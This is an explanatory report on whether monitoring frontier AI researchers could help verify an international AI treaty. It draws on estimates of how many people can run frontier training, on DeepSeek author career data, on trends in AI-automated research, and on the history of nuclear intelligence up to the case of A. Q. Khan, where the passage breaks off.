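# Monitoring frontier AI researchers to verify an AI treaty

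## Why a treaty might watch people as well as chips

An international agreement could limit frontier training runs, which train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of their day. These runs take thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for verifying such an agreement begin with the chips. Some authors also propose personnel monitoring, which means tracking where AI specialists work and what they work on to judge whether a state is complying, much as governments once watched nuclear scientists.

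### What an agreement would restrict

No agreement of this kind is in force, but a full draft exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

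The draft treaty limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip carries out. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is about a third of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in mid-2025.

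The draft also limits restricted research, meaning AI research that an agreement would ban or supervise. This covers better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered groups of chips, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling would stay free as long as it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the limits because AI could still improve through better algorithms if a treaty held back only computing power.

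### Declared and undeclared

Verification is any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance, as defined in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Its purposes are to detect breaches, deter governments from attempting them, and let honest states show that they are complying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the same three purposes.

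A treaty needs more verification when a secret violation would pose a greater threat. Harack and colleagues recount that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that believes a rival's hidden AI project could be decisive will want verification closer to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or stricter.

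Some of the evidence requires the inspected state's consent, for example to open its data centres or let inspectors speak to its staff. The verifying state can gather other evidence alone, using satellites, signal interception and similar tools that diplomats call national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term broadly, to include energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also lists ways to evade each of these methods, such as burying a data centre underground or keeping the organisation small so that few people could talk.

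Inspectors can check declared activity more easily than they can rule out undeclared activity. Chips, sites and teams are declared when a state has reported them to the inspectors under the agreement. For a declared laboratory, the inspectors have an address and a set of claims to test. If the state claims that it has no other laboratory, it can offer documents, laws and access to every site it has named, but a state with a covert project (secret AI development that breaches the agreement) could offer the same. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can give a highly credible account of what one team does and still have great trouble showing that no team anywhere does a particular kind of work.

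Inspectors have two partial remedies for hidden projects. They can require declarations and check them for omissions and inconsistencies. If they know the total quantity of some necessary input, they can also subtract what they have accounted for to work out how much a hidden project could have. For example, if they know that a country holds a million AI chips and have accounted for 990,000, a hidden project has 10,000 at most. Secret chip production would make this calculation wrong, though a country that puts money and engineers into its known factories has less of both for hidden ones.

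### Counting chips, and what slips through

Chips suit this kind of accounting because they are physical objects that few firms can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The clusters would be moved into declared facilities, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

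They would then check what the chips were doing, for example by measuring power use or rerunning a sample of the declared work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, would leave as much of this as possible to software. Both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that it reports only a verdict, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever they see.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate those with around 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because lower limits looked harder to enforce and partly because hardly any private individual owns that many.

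With the algorithms of 2025, a cluster of that size poses little threat. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, the requirement would shrink by a factor of 81, and the two-year run would take nine days on the same 16 chips. One large discovery could make this happen sooner, with little warning. The chip limits therefore remain effective only while research on algorithms is stopped, and that research can be done on much less hardware than a frontier training run.

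### How much hardware the research needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), also at MIRI, tried to measure how much less. He listed 36 algorithmic innovations used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to work out the total computation behind its experiments and the combined speed of the chips, though some papers gave too little detail for one figure or the other. He then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under a legal cap.

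About half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap of 8 H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Eight H100s is half the MIRI draft's threshold for declaring a cluster, so about half of these ideas could have come from machines that nobody had to report. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them.

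The figure could be too low or too high. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of confirming that an idea works in large models. He also excluded the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that happens after pretraining. But the researchers he studied had no reason to save computing power, and under a cap they could have run leaner experiments or run the same chips for longer. The hardware used to develop an innovation has also roughly doubled in speed each year. On that trend, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, the size at which Scher and colleagues become unsure whether anyone could find the cluster. The trend might not continue under a treaty, since it comes from years in which leading laboratories had plenty of chips.

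Separate evidence suggests that researchers can achieve only a limited amount with small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform as well as before. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

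The large gains appeared only at scale. Compared with the LSTM, an older type of network, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together account for an estimated 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models they tested were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so the largest figures rest on extrapolation.

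Small experiments can mislead. The balancing rule's predecessor, from 2020, was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. According to Scher, industry practitioners also report that many ideas that do well in small tests disappoint in larger ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large scales, but questions how far this would hold under a treaty. It suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scales because they were scaling up. Researchers confined to small clusters would look for methods that work well on small clusters, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

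The two sets of findings are compatible, as the transformer shows. Its inventors needed very little hardware to build it, but most of its value appeared later, on much more hardware. A covert project could likewise collect promising ideas on chips that inspectors would never see. To learn which ideas work at scale, and to benefit from them, it would need a larger cluster. Hiding that cluster would carry a greater risk of discovery, and if the project declared it, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods, a check that Scher rates as especially valuable. But these obstacles arise only after the ideas exist. Before then, there is almost nothing physical to find, and the best remaining sign of the work is the people doing it.

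### Three jobs for personnel monitoring

Few people can advance frontier AI, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands worldwide by Scher's estimate. Monitoring them could serve three purposes, which require different methods that fail in different ways.

One reason to watch people is to reveal an undeclared project. A secret laboratory needs staff, and experienced staff usually have to leave a visible job to join it. A verifying state could keep a watch list of named specialists, follow their employment and activity, and look for people who drop out of sight or for money spent on unexplained hiring. This is intelligence work, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* may succeed without the inspected state's cooperation, unlike interviews or a formal whistleblower programme. The evidence would be indirect, because people change jobs or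 stop publishing for many innocent reasons, and at best it would show a government where to look next. Finding nothing unusual would be only weak reassurance, since a secret team could be made up of people who were never on the list.

Another purpose of monitoring is to confirm that a declared team has stopped restricted work. Under the MIRI draft, a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek could keep running its existing models but could no longer improve them. The staff, the offices and most of the chips might stay the same, so a satellite image would show no difference. Inspectors would have to learn what the staff were working on from records, from code or from the staff themselves. They would at least know which team to check. But a researcher could do permitted work during office hours and restricted work in the evenings, and inspectors would then again have to detect an undeclared project.

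The third is to deter people from joining. Monitoring can do this without catching everyone, as long as potential recruits think the chance of exposure is high enough to matter. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. It seems most believable for companies, investors and university researchers, who have a lot to lose from breaking the law. A scientist whose own government recruits them and promises protection has much less to fear from its courts. Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest against a state's covert project, which is what a rival government would worry about most.

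All three jobs depend on research still needing skilled humans. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Such systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people. A hidden project that relied on them could need few specialists or none, which would leave chips as the only scarce input to monitor.

Authors disagree on whether personnel monitoring can work even before that point. Scher and colleagues at MIRI included interviews with researchers and checks on their employment in the draft treaty. Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative think monitoring the relevant people is likely infeasible. They would rather focus on hardware, which they consider far easier to account for in full.

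## How many people can run frontier training

Whether a government could monitor the relevant people depends partly on how many there are. Estimates range from under 150 to tens of millions because they cover different groups. The lowest covers people who could direct a frontier training run from start to finish, and the highest covers anyone who has learned the basics of machine learning.

### From 150 people to tens of millions

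The lowest figure comes from David Luan. He led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, later led Google's work on large language models, and in 2025 was running a research lab at Amazon. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, the journalist Alex Heath asked him how many people in the world could plan and carry out the training of a frontier model. Luan said he would trust "probably sub-150" people with "a giant dollar amount of compute". He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of the 150, and he put the total at probably less than 1,000.

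Luan's figure of 150 is one insider's judgement, best understood as a count of the proven leaders he knows of. The number of people who could do the job is probably larger. A company about to spend a fortune on a training run wants a leader who is very unlikely to waste it, but a government with a covert project might settle for someone less proven and accept a failed run or two. Luan, though well connected, may also be less familiar with specialists in China than with those in California.

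Scher and colleagues cite Luan in the notes to their draft treaty and estimate that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They also estimate the size of several wider groups.

| Group | Size | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People Luan would trust to lead a frontier training run | under 150 | personal judgement |
| The same people plus other very valuable contributors | under 1,000 | personal judgement |
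| Technical staff at leading AI companies | about 5,000 | published credits, plus an allowance |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 | attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | about 1 million | staff totals of ten companies |
| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | millions to tens of millions | course enrolments and website users |

The two largest groups are too broad to be much use for a watch list. For the hardware figure of 896,000, Scher and colleagues added up the entire workforces of companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Huawei. They think that only a few thousand of these employees may be crucial researchers, and that monitoring the companies would cost less than monitoring the employees. The figure for basic knowledge draws on counts such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the 4.8 million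 people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. Most of these people could not contribute to a frontier training run without years of further practice.

The conference figure is closer to what a verifying state would need, but it counts many students and omits engineers who never attend. Scher's later estimate of tens of thousands falls between the number of company staff and the number of conference attendees. A government could plausibly follow the careers of 5,000 named people, and perhaps of 50,000, but following ten million would mean monitoring much of the world's software industry.

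### Where the figure of 5,000 comes from

Scher and colleagues began with the contributor lists that companies publish with their models. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google 1,135 to Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 to Llama 3. The Chinese developers' lists were shorter, with 199 people for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Together the six lists contain 2,708 names.

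Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count their contributors this way, and other companies may also have capable staff. The researchers therefore raised the total to about 5,000. Nearly half of that estimate, about 2,300 people, is an allowance for companies they could not count.

Contributor lists also include people who do no research or engineering. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a report from Stanford's Hoover Institution, counts 197 different people on the DeepSeek-V3 paper. MIRI's sum uses 199 because two names appear under two headings each. Of the 197, 30 annotated data and 17 worked in business and compliance, so about a quarter had no research or engineering role. If the same were true of all six lists, they would contain about 2,060 researchers and engineers. This estimate is rough because companies differ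 in whom they credit.

Other errors make the count too low. Each list covers a single model and leaves out colleagues who were working on something else. None of the lists includes people who used to work at the frontier but have since retired or moved to a university or start-up. They still know how the work is done, and the MIRI draft's employment checks would cover them. The lists date from different times in 2024 and 2025, so someone who changed employers could appear twice, which would make the count too high.

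More recent figures suggest that 5,000 is now too low. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution updated its count of everyone credited on DeepSeek's main papers. The total had risen 60% in about a year, from 223 people to 356, even though the update used a stricter rule for whom to count. If all the leading companies had grown at that rate, MIRI's 5,000 would have become 8,000. This projection is crude, because DeepSeek may not be typical and its total still includes people who have left.

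DeepSeek's core group of researchers did not grow. As of 2025, 31 people had co-written all five of its main papers. By 2026 there were seven papers, and 31 people had co-written all seven. This fits Luan's expectation that many more people will learn to do valuable work but the number of places on any one project will stay limited. He compared frontier training to a sports team, where ten of the best people are worth more than 100 of average ability.

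### Which skills people have to learn on the job

Luan says the teams are small because nobody can divide the work cleanly. When a company builds a word processor, one engineer can write the save feature while another handles cloud storage. But when a company trains a frontier model, a choice in one stage can affect every other stage in unpredictable ways. He would put junior staff alongside a few people who had learned from earlier training attempts.

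People who can run frontier training have tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing the work beside others that documents cannot fully convey. This matters to a verifying state because a covert project can copy documents unnoticed, but to get tacit knowledge it must recruit someone who has it or spend time and computing power developing its own.

Large-cluster engineering probably depends most on tacit knowledge. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks, even though some of the equipment will fail. DeepSeek's summary of its V3 paper, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, gives the full training as 2.788 million chip-hours, equal to 2,000 chips running continuously for 58 days. The company reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. An engineer can read about how to achieve this, but practising it takes a large cluster,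 which few organisations have.

Pretraining is easier to learn from documents. DeepSeek and Meta have described their models' designs in detail, and a competent team could follow much of the recipe. Published papers are less helpful for judging which new ideas that work in small models will also work in large ones. People who have seen ideas fail at scale are likely to judge this better.

Data work ranges from routine to expert. DeepSeek credited about 30 annotators on each of two papers, and a covert project could hire and train people for this work without using anyone on a watch list. Deciding what a model should learn from takes more skill, but the resulting datasets are files that a thief could copy. Scher would therefore have developers secure their data, including the simulated tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

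Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, became central to frontier training more recently, and its methods have spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first of the "reasoning models" trained this way to work through problems at length. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Luan thinks newcomers get an opening whenever methods change, because established laboratories have spent years refining techniques that now matter less. He thinks DeepSeek caught up by skipping some of the earlier steps and going straight to reasoning models. Experience in this area may therefore lose value within a few years, and a list of the leading specialists of 2023 would already be out of date.

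Know-how also moves between laboratories. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes three routes: researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct a rival's methods from public information. Knowing that something is possible can also help a lot, because it persuades others to try to repeat it. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited information about how it worked.

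A watch list would record many innocent job changes, as Luan's career shows. He went from OpenAI to Google, co-founded a start-up called Adept, and then joined Amazon with most of Adept's technical team. GeekWire has since reported that he left Amazon.

Newcomers can also learn quickly. Luan said some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. He expects good recruits from physics or quantitative finance to become useful very fast if they work beside a few veterans. A covert project could therefore hire most of its staff from outside the watch list and only a handful from it. Monitors would find the veterans' disappearance harder to notice if the project needed fewer of them.

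A treaty could slow this process. If frontier training stopped, nobody could legally gain new experience of it, so the number of veterans outside covert projects would stop growing. A watch list drawn up at the start would stay fairly complete for a while. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and a covert project might need only a few years to train its own people and make up for its lack of veterans.

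### Testing scarcity against DeepSeek

If frontier skills spread mainly through a few Western laboratories and universities, a verifying state could build its watch list from the people who have studied or worked there. DeepSeek is a good test of this premise because it trained a near-frontier model in China and named the people involved.

Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic research that lists authors' institutions. They found career information for 201, of whom 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

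A watch list based on American experience would therefore have included only 24% of these authors. Adding people with experience in any other foreign country would have raised the share to 45%. The shares would have been only slightly higher among the 31 people who worked on all five papers. Of the 28 with available career information, eight had experience at American institutions and 14 had experience outside China.

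The Hoover Institution's 2026 update shows a similar pattern in the larger group. Of the 271 authors with known careers, 145 (53.5%) had only Chinese affiliations, including ten of the 31 people at the centre of the company. About 80 authors had an American affiliation, and most of those were working in China by 2026. Looking for people with foreign experience would have worked somewhat better for the central group than for the rest, but it would still have missed about a third of that group.

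These percentages are approximate. OpenAlex can mix up people who share a name, which is common among Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. The American institutions in the 2025 data include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and an organisation concerned with infants, which are unlikely to employ language model developers. Such errors would usually credit someone with another person's foreign career, so the true share of purely Chinese careers could be higher. But someone who took a degree abroad without publishing anything there could appear never to have left China.

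Publications would have been a better basis for a watch list. Zegart and Johnston found that DeepSeek's authors had a median of 24 publications and 249 citations, contrary to a popular account that young unknowns had built its models. The 31 central people had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. Many of DeepSeek's authors also came from a few well-known institutions, including 53 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliated institutes and 21 from Peking University.

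A verifying state that followed those institutions could have listed many of DeepSeek's staff before the company became famous. The list would also have included thousands of people who had never worked on a frontier training run. It would have missed some junior staff, because 22 of the 223 authors had either no profile or no recorded institution. A covert project could widen these gaps by hiring people straight from university and forbidding them to publish, and China's controls on researchers' travel could make foreign experience rarer.

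DeepSeek supports the claim that frontier teams can be small. About 150 people did research or engineering for V3, and the company named 18 core contributors to R1. But a country with strong universities can produce such a team largely by itself. A watch list of people who have already trained frontier models would be short, and it would be useful against a project that needs to recruit them but much less so against a state that can train their replacements.

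### When AI systems do the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the work, and that is becoming less true. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same work. If the trend continued, their time horizon would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028.

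AI models are still weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model at coding or mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

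This suggests that AI will replace some members of a frontier team before others. Much of the engineering consists of writing code, finding faults and making programs run faster, and computers can check much of this work. Models can already take over part of what Luan's 500 valuable contributors do. His 150 leaders are harder to replace, because their main skill is judging which expensive experiments are worth running. A covert project that would have needed 150 researchers and engineers in 2024 might soon need only a few dozen, if those few dozen had that skill.

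AI help also widens the range of people who could join. An ordinary software engineer with a strong model may be able to do work that once took years of specialist experience. Qualified staff would then be less scarce, because the project would need fewer people and could choose from a larger pool.

METR spent part of 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted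 most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts sharply in response. Its most important milestone for personnel monitoring is the "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, though their separate methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

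The forecasters wrote quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their previous model had put the probability of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report below 4%. That poor forecast is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to doubt that anyone can forecast the date to within a few months.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind predict much faster progress than is realistic. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work, which is messier than a benchmark. METR's trend implied that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed internally and 41 times what Google did. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend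 would predict.

If AI improved at real work as fast as it does on the benchmarks, doubling every 3.6 months, it would close even a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. Naam's evidence of slower growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap, but it covers only four or five months at one company, which is too little to show how long the slower growth will last.

### How long scarcity will remain useful

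Once AI can do the research without human experts, "only compute is needed", as Scher puts it. A hidden data centre could then use some of its chips to run AI systems that generate ideas and write code, and others to run the experiments. A small staff could operate it without knowing much about AI research, and none of them would be on a watch list.

Computing power might still hold such a project back. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of it limits frontier research. That possibility gives a verifying state a reason to watch chips, but not to expect that the project would need to recruit well-known people.

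If development continues without a treaty, the scarcity of experts will probably stop being a reliable obstacle to a covert project sometime between 2027 and the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project's forecasts support the early part of that range. Naam's data and the poor judgement that METR still finds in current models make a later date more plausible. The obstacle will weaken before then, because each improvement in AI reduces the number of experts a project needs.

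A treaty could preserve it for longer, but only if the treaty came into force before AI could do most of the research and then stopped further improvement. Once capable systems existed, inspectors would also have to keep them away from covert projects. Scher suggests tighter security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and restrictions that let monitored chips run only approved models. He doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state, and the restrictions would not apply to chips the inspectors had not found. The United States and China could get capable models more easily, since the companies that hold many of the most capable ones are on their territory.

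## What watching nuclear scientists revealed and what it missed

Nuclear weapons programmes needed experts, and governments and inspectors spent much of the twentieth century trying to track the people in them. They sometimes identified the right people years in advance, but they rarely learned what a programme had achieved until they had access to its sites, materials or an insider.

### Flerov and the empty journals

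In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist training as an air force engineer, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, according to The New York Review of Books in its 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

American physicists had themselves decided to keep sensitive nuclear fission research out of journals. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to stop colleagues in several countries from publishing on fission. The plan failed when a team in Paris refused. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee was withholding every sensitive paper, without any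 order from the government.

The censorship protected some valuable results. The physicists had already held back a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that it wouldn't, and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it. However, the secrecy itself was noticeable. Time magazine reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

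Flerov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, and then in April 1942 to Stalin. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Soviet intelligence had obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee judged that an atomic bomb was feasible. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center credits both scientists and spies with prompting it. Flerov had already failed to persuade colleagues and officials, so his inference would probably have achieved little without the stolen report.

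Flerov's inference was also riskier than its success suggests. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had moved to other war work. An American who applied his reasoning to the Soviet Union would have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist.

### The search for a German bomb

American scientists feared from the start that Germany was ahead. The historian Vince Houghton recounts that the US government first tried to locate German bomb plants by their need for water and electricity. Vannevar Bush, the president's science adviser, gave up on this method in September 1942 because the German grid had enough spare power to supply a hidden plant. In December he reported that "almost no real information" was available.

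The search then turned to people in September 1943, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, scientific head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, gave its intelligence officer Robert Furman a list of leading German specialists to watch. Oppenheimer argued that Germany could hardly run a programme without them. He also advised Furman to track purchases of uranium and graphite, and to test rivers for radioactivity downstream of suspicious plants.

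An office in London did much of the tracing. Its head, Horace Calvert, expected that finding a few famous physicists would lead him to the rest, since a bomb project would have to bring them together. His staff read German newspapers and physics journals and questioned refugees and anti-Nazi scientists in neutral countries. They eventually found recent addresses for most of the people they were looking for.

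The Americans could not tell from an address what a physicist was working on, and they misread the best clue they had. German journals were still printing articles on atomic physics and isotope separation that American censors would have blocked. The simplest explanation was that Germany was not trying very hard to build a bomb, but American analysts decided that the Nazis were publishing the articles to deceive them.

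In Britain, the physicist Rudolf Peierls used similar evidence and reached the right conclusion. He explained his method in an oral history recording, the American Institute of Physics' *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*. A German journal listed the physics lectures at every university each semester. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous physicist, was missing from the lists, and a student in Leipzig had thanked another professor for help on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was "up to something". But nearly all the other physicists were teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, whereas a British or American list would have shown many absences. Peierls inferred that Germany was doing some mild work but had "no crash program".

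Peierls looked at the whole profession, so he could tell a few absences from a mass mobilisation. The lecture lists he used were also hard to fake, since local students would have noticed if a listed lecturer never appeared. But he was recalling this after the war, when he knew he had been right.

The Americans wanted more certainty, so they sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany and find the physicists and their laboratories. In Paris, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the team that Germany had made little progress and named German scientists who had visited his laboratory. In November 1944, the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb.

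General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, still could not rule out a German atomic bomb while the roughly 1,200 tons of uranium ore that Germany had taken from Belgium in 1940 was missing. In April 1945, his men found about 1,100 tons of it near Stassfurt. In a memo he wrote then, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), Groves concluded that capturing the ore ruled out a German bomb.

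In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on Houghton's later book, Timothy McDonnell argues that the United States became confident only because an invasion gave it access to the scientists and their facilities. A treaty would have to produce that confidence without an invasion. Joshua Rovner adds that wrongly suspecting Germany did the Allies little harm, since they were already at war with it, while missing a real German bomb could have been disastrous. A false alarm can do much more harm in peacetime.

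Britain then held ten of the captured scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When one of them wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, reproduces the British report on their reaction to Hiroshima, which describes them as "completely staggered". At first they thought the announcement was a bluff.

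The Farm Hall recordings confirmed how far behind the German scientists had been, but Germany had already surrendered and no decision depended on the answer. The recordings revealed less about the scientists' motives, even though few inspectors will ever have better access to private conversations. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* recounts that the scientists soon began discussing whether they had wanted to build a bomb for Hitler. Britain and the United States declassified the transcripts in 1992, and historians still disagree about this.

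### Hidden from Germany but not from Stalin

The shock at Farm Hall shows how well the Manhattan Project had kept its secret from Germany's scientists, even though it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Others in Germany may still have known about it. *What Did the Nazis Know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) points out that German agents could have learned something that their superiors disbelieved or failed to pass on.

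The Soviet Union learned far more because it had sources inside the Los Alamos laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came there with the British team, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets.

All three worked under close surveillance. Security officers at Los Alamos opened letters and restricted travel, and counterintelligence agents followed Oppenheimer because of his left-wing friends. None of this exposed Fuchs, whom the British had cleared. American codebreakers identified him only in 1949, from wartime Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950. Close monitoring of a known group of people, at sites their own government controlled, had missed Fuchs's spying, the most damaging thing any of them was doing.

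Soviet leaders could not accept their informants' reports on trust alone, either. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, feared that the material from Britain was planted. Soviet physicists rechecked Fuchs's description.

The United States had no comparable source in the Soviet programme. On 1 July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight weeks later, on 29 August. American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the explosion, and Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), writes that the test might otherwise have stayed secret. Several American scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union could test a bomb by 1949. Nancy Gallagher, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that officials had pushed scientists like them out of the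 debate.

### A. Q. Khan

Dutch security officials had a much better opportunity in the 1970s, because the man they suspected was living in the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972 that did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo helping to translate secret German designs.

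Frits Veerman, a colleague and friend, became suspicious of Khan and told his superiors. Khan also asked unusually specific questions about centrifuge parts at a trade fair in 1975, and the firm moved him to less sensitive work. That December he left for Pakistan and did not return. He took centrifuge designs with him and knew which European companies made the parts.

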